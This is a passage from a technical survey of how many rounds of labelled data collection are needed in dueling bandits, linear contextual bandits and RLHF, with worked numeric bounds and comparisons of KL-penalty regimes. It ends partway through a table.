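The stronger assumptions allow the learner to make fewer comparisons. The learner picks a random set of about √K options, called seeds, and compares the remaining options only with them. If some option clearly beats every seed, the learner keeps only the options that beat all the seeds and returns to comparing every pair. On average, at most √K options are left. This replaces the factor K in front of the sum with √K and uses at most one extra round. Repeating this with new seeds reduces the factor to K^0.39 with two extra rounds and K^0.17 with ten. With 100 options, the factor falls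 from 10 to 6 and then to 2.2. Another version picks a single undefeated seed in each round and compares the other options with it. Its worst-case regret grows only like K·R·N^(1/R)·log N/ε_min, but it needs up to 2R + 1 rounds.

Even under the stronger assumptions, any algorithm with R rounds has regret of at least order K·N^(1/R)/ε_min on some problem, up to a factor polynomial in R. The proof considers R possible sizes for the gap. For at least one of these sizes, the learner must commit to many comparisons in a single round before there is enough data to detect the gap. Learning from comparisons therefore requires about as many rounds as learning from scores. Keeping regret to a power of log N requires at least log N/log log N rounds.

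In experiments with 100,000 comparisons, the single-seed version with R = 16 did about as well as the best fully sequential algorithm on four datasets, including one of preferences among 16 kinds of sushi. Counting its extra rounds, it may have used up to 33 rounds. Its regret was higher with R = 8 and higher still with R = 2.

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, remove the K² factor from the log N term without the stronger assumptions. In each round, their algorithm picks as its candidate the option that has clearly beaten the most others. It compares the options that have lost to the candidate only with the candidate, and compares each remaining option with all the survivors. Once the best option is the candidate and has beaten all the rest, a round involves K − 1 pairs instead of K(K − 1)/2. With about log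 N rounds, the regret is of order

K²·log K·log(log K/ε_min)/ε_min² + the sum of log(KN)/ε over the worse options.

The first term doesn't grow with N, so this bound is better when N is large enough. But with ten options, ε_min = 0.1 and a million comparisons, the first term alone is about 72,000, ignoring constants, while the earlier bound of K²·log N/ε_min is about 14,000. The new algorithm may still do well in practice, since it used only about log N rounds on several real datasets and came close to fully sequential algorithms.

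### When only the final choice matters

The discussion so far concerns regret. If only the suboptimality of the final choice matters, as is usually the case with paid annotators, the number of rounds is much less important in the worst case.

Suppose the learner tests each of the K options N/K times in a single round and picks the one with the highest average. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 95%, every average is within √(K·log(40K)/(2N)) of its true value. The chosen option then falls short of the best by at most twice that amount. With ten options and a million trials, the shortfall is at most 0.011. Even a fully adaptive learner cannot guarantee a shortfall of smaller order than √(K/N), which is about 0.003 in this example, so one uniform round achieves the best worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor. However, it does not limit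 regret, which grows in proportion to N.

A similar calculation works for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The developer pairs the options at random and picks the one with the largest share of wins. If no two rewards differ by more than 1, the slope of the logistic curve is at least 0.197, so a difference in reward produces a difference in win share at least 0.197 times as large. Errors in the win shares therefore become errors in reward at most about five times as large, and the rate in K and N stays the same.

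Research on identification with few rounds broadly agrees. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, study how many trials a learner needs to find the best of several options when the number of rounds is fixed. *Streaming Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (2020) restates their lower bound. To find an option within ε of the best with probability at least 3/4, a learner with R rounds needs at least about

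(K/(ε²·R⁴))·log log … log K

trials, where the logarithm is applied R times. With one round, the bound is K·log K/ε², so a single round can cost a factor of log K compared with the K/ε² that a fully adaptive learner needs. With two rounds, the bound falls to K·log log K/(16ε²). Leaving constants aside, this exceeds K/ε² only if K is a number with thousands of digits. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (2021) makes the same criticism in general terms and adds that the bound misses the main advantage of adaptivity, which is that the learner can adjust to how difficult the problem is.

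That advantage can be large. Suppose the best of 100 options is 0.02 ahead of the second and 0.3 ahead of the other 98. For scores between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.02 between two averages is four standard deviations if each option has 20,000 trials. Testing every option that often in one round would take two million trials. With two rounds, the developer could first test each option 100 times, which makes a gap of 0.3 about four standard deviations, and then give only the top two 20,000 trials each, for a total of 50,000. At the illustrative prices given earlier, an additional round costs as much as 11,400 comparisons, so the second round would save far more than it costs if the developer needed to know which option was best. A developer who could accept a shortfall of 0.02 could stop after the first 10,000 trials and choose either of the top two.

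## How many rounds are needed when a reward model generalises across prompts

A developer choosing among K finished models has to test each one. When the developer is training a language model, a label on one prompt also changes the estimated rewards of responses to other prompts. In the linear model introduced earlier, all rewards depend on the same d weights, so the number of features d largely replaces K. Guarantees for this setting range from one round to many times d, depending mainly on how the learner picks responses within a round and whether it can predict the prompts.

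### A guarantee with about d log d rounds

Xiong and colleagues prove a bound for comparisons collected in batches. In each round, two policies answer m prompts. One is the best guess, which is the Gibbs policy for the rewards that best fit the labels so far. The other is an exploring policy, which the learner picks to differ from the best guess where the data are least informative. If ε is the target suboptimality, the theorem uses

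m = d/(γ²ε²) comparisons per round and R ≈ d log d rounds.

With high probability, the learner's best guess in at least one round then falls short of the optimal policy by at most about ε. This takes about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. As before, γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of B. When the curve is flatter, labels depend less on the reward, so the learner needs more of them.

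The table sets B = 1 and ε = 0.1, which makes γ 0.197.

| Features (d) | Rounds (R) | Comparisons per round (m) | Comparisons in total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 25,900 | 931,000 |
| 100 | 648 | 259,000 | 168 million |
| 4,096 | 43,800 | 10.6 million | 464 billion |

These figures omit constant factors, so they can't be used to plan how many rounds to run. But the worst-case number of rounds grows slightly faster than d, and Anthropic and Meta replaced their policies only about five to fifteen times while training models with thousands of features. Their data is probably far from the worst case. If nearly all feature differences lie in ten directions, the main quantity in the proof grows roughly as if d were ten.

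### Why some round has little left to learn

The proof tracks the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures how much information the data contain across all directions. The proof divides each round's sum of zzᵀ by m, so a whole round counts as one average comparison. Let Σ_t be the matrix at the start of round t, with Σ_1 = λI, and let u_t² be the average of zᵀΣ_t⁻¹z over the comparisons in that round. Then u_t is roughly the uncertainty about these comparisons before they are labelled.

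1. Round t multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + u_t². The exact factor is a product of terms 1 + a, where the a's are non-negative and add up to u_t², and such a product is at least one plus the sum.
2. The determinant can grow only so far. For a given trace, it is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal. Features have length at most 1, so z has length at most 2 and a round adds at most 4 to the trace. Over R rounds, the logarithm of the determinant therefore rises by at most d·log(1 + 4R/(λd)).
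3. The sum of log(1 + u_t²) over all rounds cannot exceed this limit. At least one round is no higher than the average, so in that round log(1 + u_t²) is at most (d/R)·log(1 + 4R/(λd)). If R is about d times the logarithm, u_t is at most a small constant.
4. In that round, the best guess is close to optimal. By Cauchy-Schwarz, its shortfall is at most the uncertainty in the direction of the optimal policy times the length of the error in θ. The exploring policy has the greatest uncertainty of all the candidates, and the optimal policy is very likely among them, so the uncertainty is at most about u_t. The length of the error is about √(d·log(R/δ)/(γ²m)), where δ is the chance of failure. With m = d/(γ²ε²), that is ε times the square root of a logarithm.

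The batch size therefore controls how accurately the learner estimates the weights, and the number of rounds controls how many directions it explores. The bound allows for a round in which every comparison points in the same direction. Adding more such comparisons would give no information about the other d − 1 directions, so a larger batch cannot make up for having too few rounds.

### Reading the round count correctly

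Xiong and colleagues define the number of rounds as the smallest whole number n with n ≥ d log n. Taken literally, that number is 1, because log 1 = 0. For d = 10, the inequality fails from n = 2 to n = 35 and holds again from n = 36. They must mean the point where it starts to hold again, because with one round the proof bounds 1 + u_t² only by (1 + 4/(λd))^d, which is more than 10¹¹ for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

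The definition also omits the target ε, although the proof depends on it through λ. The theorem sets λ in proportion to d·log(R/δ)/(mγ²B²), which becomes ε²·log(R/δ)/B² after substituting the batch size. A smaller ε therefore gives a smaller λ, so the determinant starts smaller and has more room to grow. For d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a round with u_t below 1.9 takes 36 rounds when ε = 0.1, 71 when ε = 0.01 and 104 when ε = 0.001. The number of rounds thus includes a term of about d·log(1/ε).

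Larger batches can remove this term. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of the determinant argument that counts every comparison in full instead of dividing by m. A round is called informative if its average squared uncertainty is at least τ. Such a round multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + mτ, while the logarithm of the determinant can rise by at most about d·log m in total, so there are at most about d·log m/log(mτ) informative rounds. This bound equals 2d if m = 1/τ², however small τ is, and 6d if m = 1/τ^1.2. For one-step problems, the paper's algorithm needs batch sizes proportional to d⁶/ε⁴ to finish in 2d + 1 rounds, or d^3.6/ε^2.4 to finish in 6d + 1. With ε = 0.1, cutting the rounds from 6d + 1 to 2d + 1 raises the factor that depends on ε from about 250 to 10,000.

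Finally, step 3 doesn't identify the good round, so the developer needs the validation set mentioned earlier. Measuring the win rate of each of 36 policies against the reference policy, with a standard error of two percentage points, takes 625 comparisons per policy, or 22,500 in all. The developer could also choose a round without labels, because the proof's bound applies to any round in which u_t is small, and they can calculate u_t from the features. The algorithm in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar measurement to decide when to stop. But a small u_t indicates a good round only if the rewards are linear in the features, an assumption that a validation set of human comparisons doesn't require.

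### Updating when the determinant has doubled

A learner can use the data to choose when to change its policy, rather than fixing the batch size in advance. A common rule is to keep the current policy until the determinant exceeds twice its value at the last update. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) uses this rule to limit how often a learner changes its action. The idea goes back to a 2011 algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári.

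The rule does little harm because the old matrix still gives a good estimate of the uncertainty until the determinant doubles. Suppose A is the matrix at the last update and B is the current one. New data can only add information, so every eigenvalue of A^(−1/2)·B·A^(−1/2) is at least 1. Their product is det(B)/det(A), which is at most 2, so no eigenvalue exceeds 2. The uncertainty calculated from the old matrix is therefore at most √2 times the current uncertainty in any direction.

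The limit on the determinant also limits the number of updates. If z has length at most 1 and λ = 1, the determinant can double at most d·log₂(1 + N/d) times in N comparisons. With ten features, that allows at most 99 updates for 10,000 comparisons and 166 for a million. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is about 19,100 updates, so the rule would save a developer very little.

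Many of these updates come early. If the comparisons cover ten directions evenly, the determinant doubles about 34 times in the first 100 comparisons and 65 times in the next 9,900. Later rounds grow by only about 7% each, because 7% more information in all ten directions doubles the determinant. Waiting for a 16-fold increase is more practical. This cuts the maximum for 10,000 comparisons from 99 updates to 24, and the old uncertainties are then at most four times too large. An existing dataset can replace some of the early updates.

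The unweighted covariance matrix doesn't depend on labels, so the developer can calculate where a round should end as soon as the current policies have generated their responses. The developer can't yet do this for later rounds, because their policies depend on labels that don't exist yet. The weighted matrix of Li and colleagues does require labels, because it uses estimated rewards.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* raises a practical objection to rules of this kind. Preparing a new policy takes time, so a developer often can't change policies as soon as the data trigger a switch. A contract for weekly batches creates the same problem. Infrequent updates have another benefit in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they let the learner obtain many preference labels in parallel. The labels compare pairs of trajectories, which are sequences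 of states and actions, and the learner uses experimental design to decide which pairs to submit.

### Prompts from a fixed distribution

The determinant-doubling rule works even if an adversary chooses the prompts. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, show that about d log N policy changes are then necessary and sufficient to keep the regret near its minimum, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. A learner with fixed batches needs far more, at least about √N batches according to an earlier result they cite, or 1,000 for a million trials. This is because an adversary can wait for a batch to begin and then send a new kind of prompt until it ends, while the learner receives no feedback. Under the doubling rule, unfamiliar prompts raise the determinant quickly and so trigger an update.

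If the prompts instead come independently from a fixed distribution, Ruan and colleagues prove that about log log N batches are enough. With R batches, the regret is at most about

√(d·log K)·N^(1/(2−2^(1−R))),

where K is now the number of possible responses to a prompt. The power of N is the same as for a fixed set of K options, so four or five rounds again suffice for a million trials.

Their method explores many directions within a round. It builds on optimal experimental design, which chooses how often to test each option to minimise the largest uncertainty. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, for a fixed set of options, some design reduces the squared uncertainty about every option to at most d/n after n trials. The earlier example had two pairs of answers about South Africa's president, with feature differences (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Giving half of the comparisons to each pair achieves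 this limit. After 100 comparisons, the uncertainty is 0.14 for both pairs, whereas putting all 100 on the old pair gave 0.10 for that pair and 0.96 for the other.

Ruan and colleagues extend the design to prompts that vary. They use a sample of prompts to learn a randomised policy that keeps the average uncertainty low across the whole distribution of prompts. Because each round covers all directions, further rounds are needed only to drop responses that the labels have shown to be poor.

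This method is computationally heavy, however. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, give its running time as about K·d⁴·N·log N. They reduce this to K·d²·N·log log N while keeping about log log N updates. Within a round, their learner may react to anything except the rewards. For example, after choosing a response that covers one direction, it can choose the next to cover another. A developer could do the same while waiting for labels, because adding a chosen pair to the covariance matrix requires no annotation. Yu and Oh also prove near-optimal regret both when K is small and when it is so large that the best possible rate is d√N. The second case applies to language models because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with response length.

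These proofs assume that the rewards are linear in known features, or pass through a known curve such as the logistic. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) allows any class of reward models that contains the true one. Each round is twice as long as the one before, so a million trials take 20 rounds. The learner fits a reward model to the latest round's data alone, then mixes policies that range from uniformly random to strongly favouring the responses with the highest predicted rewards. The randomness makes the learner explore without having to calculate uncertainty. But the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of possible responses, so it is uninformative for free-form text. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) assumes only that rewards vary smoothly with the prompt's features.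 There too, batching raises the attainable regret only when the number of batches is below a threshold of order log log N.

### Planning a single round

All of these schedules except the first aim for low regret. *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Zanette, Dong and colleagues, 2021) shows that one round can be enough if only the final policy matters. Its two-stage method requires known features and a collection of past prompts, but no labels before the round begins.

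1. The planner goes through the past prompts one at a time. For each, it picks the response with the greatest uncertainty and adds that response's features to the covariance matrix, as if it had observed a reward. It saves a new version of the policy whenever the determinant doubles.
2. The sampler collects the real data. For each new prompt, it picks one of the planner's steps at random and follows the policy that was in force at that step.

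The planner can simulate a long sequence of policy changes because uncertainty doesn't depend on rewards. The sampler then uses all these policies in a single round, and the resulting covariance matrix is close to the planner's.

For large sets of responses, about d²/ε² rewards are enough to find a policy within 2ε of the best, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. The planner needs about the same number of past prompts if λ is about d, or d times as many if λ = 1. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, this means about a million rewards and between one million and 100 million prompts. In experiments on simulated data and a Yahoo search-ranking dataset, the method worked well with equal numbers of prompts and rewards, even when λ was below 1. The theorem depends on having past prompts. Zanette and colleagues show that a learner without them or other prior information can do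 little better than respond at random, which may take a number of trials exponential in d.

The same plan should work for comparisons if each option is a pair of responses with feature difference z. Logistic regression would replace least squares and multiply the number of labels by about 1/γ², for a total of d²/(γ²ε²). Xiong and colleagues spread the same total over d log d rounds, so their rounds don't save labels in the worst case. But the rounds let the learner concentrate on promising responses, which can help when most are clearly bad, as it did with 100 options.

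Later papers relax other assumptions. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) studies static plans for nonlinear rewards. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) lets the learner choose the prompts too, and uses the planner and sampler as a baseline.

### When one round cannot be enough

In problems with several steps, a single round may be insufficient even for a learner that cares only about the final policy. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* considers tasks with H steps, in which each action affects the next situation. In its hardest example, one of d situations at each step leads onward and the rest are dead ends. A learner acting at random stays on the right path for k steps with probability 1/dᵏ, so m attempts reveal only about log m/log d further steps. The learner must then deploy a new policy that follows the known part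 of the path and explores beyond it. The resulting lower bound is

(H − 2)/(2·⌈log_d(mH)⌉)

deployments, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With ten features, 100 steps and 100,000 attempts per deployment, this is seven. If every deployed policy must be deterministic, the bound rises to (d − 1)(H − 1)/2, or about 445, because each deployment then explores only one path. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs just H deployments with randomised policies, provided that some policy can reach every direction.

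Neither bound applies to a task with one step, because the bound for deterministic policies is zero when H = 1 and the other requires at least three steps. Comparing two complete responses is a one-step problem, even though each response contains many tokens. The developer knows exactly how adding a token changes the text, so there are no unknown transitions to learn. But in a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last one, and the developer can't predict it. Nor can the developer predict how an unfamiliar system will respond to a coding agent. Developers who train models for such tasks may need more rounds than the one-step theorems suggest.

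Less is settled for multi-step problems. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes log log N batches as established for bandits, but work on the multi-step case as only recently begun. For tasks with linear structure, *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, lists a lower bound of order dH·log log N policy changes and an upper bound of order dH times the logarithm of the number of attempts. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* provides experiments rather than bounds. Existing methods often made no progress when they were limited to as few deployments as the paper's own method.

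### Why the counts differ

The table compares the one-step results for ten features and a million comparisons or trials, leaving constants aside.

| How the learner collects data | Score | Rounds or updates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned mixture of policies, known features | Suboptimality | 1 | 1 |
| A designed mixture in each round, prompts from a fixed distribution | Regret | log log N | 4 |
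| Rounds that double in length, general reward models | Regret | log N | 20 |
| One exploring policy per round, prompts from a fixed distribution | Suboptimality | d log d | 36 |
| Determinant doubling, prompts in any order | Regret | d log N | up to 166 |
| Fixed batches, prompts in any order | Regret | at least √N | 1,000 |

Low regret takes more than one round because the learner must stop using poor responses and can identify them only from labels. Unpredictable prompts add more rounds because the learner can't plan to cover directions it hasn't yet seen. Xiong and colleagues' count of 36 rounds is large because their algorithm uses one exploring policy per round. The two earlier reasons don't apply, since their prompts come from a fixed distribution and their score is suboptimality rather than regret. The count is an upper bound for their algorithm, and they don't prove that every algorithm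 needs that many rounds. A developer who samples from a varied set of policies in each round, as Anthropic and Meta did to some extent, can reasonably expect to need fewer.

The low round counts depend on the features staying fixed. In practice, refitting a reward model changes its features, and the new policy may write responses that the old features describe poorly. A plan made before any labels are collected can't account for either change. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the sampling policy works better than using the initial policy throughout, and that the gain grows as the periods get shorter. Shorter periods also mean training more models, so the paper's method makes small updates to the existing reward model and policy as labels arrive instead of training new ones.

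## How the penalty for leaving the starting model affects the number of rounds

Xiong and colleagues include the KL penalty in their objective but do not use it in the proof that gives d log d rounds. The penalty keeps every candidate policy within a known distance of the reference policy, so responses from the reference policy are informative about all of them. When the penalty is strong, one or two rounds can be enough. Most of the papers below write the KL weight as 1/η, so their formulas look different from the ones here.

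### How far a Gibbs policy can move

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The multiplier exp(r(a)/η) in the Gibbs policy is then between 1 and exp(1/η), and so is Z, its average over responses from the reference policy. For every response, therefore,

exp(−1/η) ≤ π(a)/π0(a) ≤ exp(1/η).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* bases its analysis on this bound. The bound implies that the average of any non-negative quantity, such as the squared error of an estimated reward, is at most exp(1/η) times as large under a Gibbs policy as under the reference policy. One round sampled from the reference policy therefore covers every candidate, but the average error under a candidate can be larger by up to this factor. The factor is 2.7 at η = 1, 7.4 at η = 0.5, 22,000 at η = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at η = 0.01. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim,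 Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of η in practice.

This is a worst case. The ratio cannot exceed 1/π0(a), so if the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.3, no policy can raise that by a factor of more than 3.3. The ratio can be large only when good responses are rare under the reference policy. Suppose that η = 0.1 and the reference policy gives an answer with reward 1 once in 5,000 responses, and its other answers have reward 0. The Gibbs policy would give the good answer about four times in five, and the reference policy scores 0.17 lower than the Gibbs policy when the penalty is included. But a batch of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy has a two-in-three chance of missing the good answer.

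### Why small reward errors cost little

Without a penalty, the loss is proportional to the error in the estimated rewards, so reaching a suboptimality of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons, as it did for a fixed set of options.

With the penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Let Δ be the error in the estimated reward. The fitted Gibbs policy π̂ is then the optimal policy reweighted by exp(Δ/η), and its shortfall is η·KL(π̂‖π\*), as shown earlier. For small errors this gives

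J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2η),

where the variance is over responses from π\*. There is no term proportional to Δ itself because π\* is at the top of a smooth curve, where a small step sideways loses almost no height. In the example of the two answers about South Africa's president with η = 1, estimating the reward gap as 0.9 instead of 0.8 costs 0.00125. Estimating it as 1.0 doubles the error and costs 0.0050, four times as much.

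Since the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, reaching a suboptimality of ε with the penalty takes only about 1/(ηε) comparisons. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 at η = 1 and 1,000 at η = 0.1, compared with 10,000 without the penalty. The advantage disappears once η is as small as ε.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for errors of any size. The shortfall is at most 1/η times the mean squared error under some Gibbs policy whose rewards lie between the estimated and the true ones. The paper also proves that on some problems every algorithm needs at least about L/(ηε) or L/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller, where L is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For a linear model with d features, L is roughly d.

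Combining the quadratic loss with the bound on the ratio gives a guarantee for a single round. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the Gibbs policy fitted to comparisons from the reference policy is within ε of optimal if their number is at least

(6/η)·exp(1 + 2/η)·(L + log(1/δ))/ε.

The table evaluates this formula, constants included, for a million candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

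| KL weight (η) | Largest ratio, exp(1/η) | Comparisons in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 203,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 3.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 130 trillion |

A developer could meet the guarantee's requirements at η = 1, but the guarantee is useless for planning at η = 0.1. Even then, a single round may work well on problems where good responses are common.

### A schedule with one policy change

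Zhao and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by adding a second round.

1. Collect m1 comparisons of responses from the reference policy.
2. Fit a reward model to them and calculate its Gibbs policy.
3. Collect m2 comparisons of responses from this fitted policy.
4. Refit the reward model to all m1 + m2 comparisons and return the new Gibbs policy.

The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the developer can calculate Gibbs policies exactly. It also requires the reference policy to have good coverage. Good coverage means that, for any two candidate reward functions, the squared disagreement on any single response is at most D² times their average squared disagreement over responses from the reference policy, after allowing for a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. In the linear model, a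 reference policy designed for coverage can reduce D² to about d. Developers choose their reference policy for other reasons, so its D² may be much larger.

Under these assumptions, a suboptimality of order ε takes about

m1 = D²·L/η² and m2 = L/(ηε)

comparisons, apart from logarithms and a factor of e^B for rewards up to B. The coverage term D² appears only in the first batch, so it adds to the total instead of multiplying it. This works because the first batch only has to estimate every reward to within about η, however small ε is. The first fitted policy then gives each response a probability within a factor of e⁴, or 55, of what the policies in the error bound give it. The second batch comes from that fitted policy, so it covers the responses that matter up to a constant, and only its size depends on ε. A developer who drew every comparison from the reference policy would need D²·L/(ηε)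 of them.

The table compares these totals for L = D² = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants. The first column of totals uses the exp(1/η) bound, and the second uses D².

| η | Reference policy only, exp(1/η) | Reference policy only, D² | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 220 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁴⁸ | 1 million | 1.1 million |

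In the last row, η equals ε, so the first batch has to be as precise as the final answer and the second round saves nothing.

The condition on D² concerns rewards. If the developer instead knows only that no relevant policy raises a response's probability by more than a factor of C, Zhao and colleagues prove a total of C·L/(ηε), in which the coverage factor C is again a multiplier. They leave open whether coverage could be an added term.

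### More rounds in place of coverage

Kim and colleagues show how further rounds can do the same job. They analyse direct preference optimization in batches, where both responses come from the current policy and the developer fits the next policy to the latest batch alone. Let ρ be the distance between the current policy's weights and the best ones, measured in units of reward divided by η, so that it starts at about 1/η. In their hardest example, coverage of the best policy worsens like e^ρ. After a round of m comparisons, the new distance is then given by

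ρ_new² ≈ e^ρ/(η²m),

leaving out logarithms, constants and the number of features.

With η = 0.1 and 88,000 comparisons per round, the distance falls from 10 to 5, 0.41 and 0.04 over three rounds. The coverage factor is 22,000 in the first round, e⁵ (148) in the second and 1.5 in the third. The shortfall is at most ηρ², which is 0.017 after two rounds and 0.0002 after three. By the same formula, reaching the three-round accuracy by sampling only from the reference policy would take 1.3 billion comparisons. Kim and colleagues also prove that, on their hardest problems, no method that samples only from the reference policy can avoid the coverage factor.

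If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the developer can make up for poor coverage with a large first batch and a few progressively smaller ones, then collect another large batch for precision. This takes about log(1/η) rounds plus the final one, regardless of the target accuracy.

The first batch still has to be large enough to contain some good responses. For any η below about 0.087, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a problem with two responses on which online direct preference optimization can fail for a long time. It has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 short of optimal until it has made ½·exp(1/(8η)) comparisons, which is about 134,000 at η = 0.01. The same holds if the developer updates in large batches or trains on a single dataset. The current policy almost never produces the better response, so further rounds of sampling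 from it don't help.

Kim and colleagues remove the coverage factor with a different sampler and only two rounds. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which they calculate in advance by optimal experimental design so that it covers every feature direction. For small ε, each round then needs about d/(ηε) comparisons. The features must be known, and the developer must be able to show annotators responses that the model would hardly ever write. The method also solves a separate design problem for every prompt, which would be difficult with free-form text.

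### Logarithmic regret and greedy sampling

The quadratic loss also lowers regret. If the shortfall after t comparisons is about 1/(ηt), the total over N comparisons is about (log N)/η, whereas a shortfall of 1/√t adds up to about 2√N.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove logarithmic regret with no coverage assumption and no exponential factor. Their learner receives scores instead of comparisons, adds an optimistic bonus to uncertain rewards, and updates its policy after every score. They don't prove a batched version. For linear rewards, the determinant-doubling rule would probably give one, because the proof bounds each shortfall by a squared uncertainty, and waiting for the determinant to double increases that squared uncertainty by a factor of at most two.

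Greedy sampling drops the bonus and samples from the Gibbs policy for the best-fitting rewards. It can still explore because no Gibbs policy reduces a response's probability by a factor of more than exp(1/η). In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the first response comes from the fitted policy and the second from the reference policy, and the learner refits after every comparison. The paper proves logarithmic regret, but not for a batched version. Its regret counts only the first response. If users saw both responses, as Li and colleagues assume, the regret would grow in proportion to N because the reference policy never improves.

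Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the other main term from the bound, the eluder dimension. This measures how often new data can surprise the learner, and for linear rewards it is about d times a logarithm. Their regret is of order

(1/η)·exp(2/η)·log N·(L + log(N/δ)).

They too refit at every step and state no batched theorem, but their main lemma for scores holds for any sequence of sampling policies, including one that rarely changes, so a batched version needs only one more step. Suppose the rounds double in length, as in the schedule of Attias and colleagues, whose objective has no KL penalty. The policy in use is then always fitted to at least about half of the data collected so far, so using about log N rounds would at most roughly double the regret bound. The argument should carry over to comparisons, where the bound has the same order.

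### When the penalty is weak

As η falls, the exponential factor quickly makes the greedy guarantees uninformative. With a million trials, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the proof by Wang and colleagues bounds the last policy's shortfall by 0.03 at η = 1. For η below about 0.43, the bound exceeds 1, but even the untrained reference policy has a shortfall of at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

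Wang and colleagues compare the bounds for greedy sampling and optimistic bonuses. The greedy bound is lower if exp(2/η)·log N is less than the eluder dimension. For a million trials, this quantity is about 100 at η = 1, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee for a model with thousands of features. With a weaker penalty, η = 0.1, this quantity is 6.7 billion. In their simulation, with three prompts, three responses and 5,000 trials, greedy sampling had lower regret under strong and moderate penalties and higher regret under weak ones. The experiments in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* used only η = 1, where greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism.

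Even without an exponential factor, a weak penalty can remove the benefit. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that regret over N trials with K options is of order (K/η)·log²N, or √(KN·log N) when the penalty η is weak. With ten options and a million trials, the two expressions are equal at η = 0.16, ignoring constants. At η = 0.1, the first is 19,000 and the second is 12,000.

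*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential factor with a coverage assumption, in a model that allows cyclic preferences. The second response in each comparison comes from an exploration policy that covers every feature direction. The regret is then of order d⁴·log²N/(ηc), where c measures the least-covered direction and is at most 1/d. For ten features, η = 0.1 and a million comparisons, this is at least 130 million, so this bound is also uninformative at that scale. The paper also analyses a schedule with a single policy change, in which the learner explores for a fixed period and then commits to the fitted policy. Its regret bound grows like √N instead of log²N but depends less on the number of features.

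## Learning from an existing dataset before the first round

A developer with n0 existing comparisons can fit a reward model and train a first policy before paying for any new labels. The one-round guarantees for strong KL penalties assume that the reference policy generated the responses. But in an existing dataset, other models often generated them, and some kinds of response may be rare.

### Why the highest fitted reward can mislead

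*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and four responses. The responses have features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 many times, but responses 2 and 3 only once.

Response 3 is better than response 2, but there is a 27% chance that the single label comparing them favours response 2. If it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the model allows, because no other label affects that weight. Response 1 then gets the highest fitted reward, although its true reward is 1.0 lower than response 4's. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is.

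The table shows the unlucky case with 1,001 comparisons, assuming the labels on the frequent pair match their expected proportions. As in the original example, the weights sum to zero and have length at most 2. Uncertainty is relative to response 3, with λ = 1.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Uncertainty | Fitted reward − 3 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
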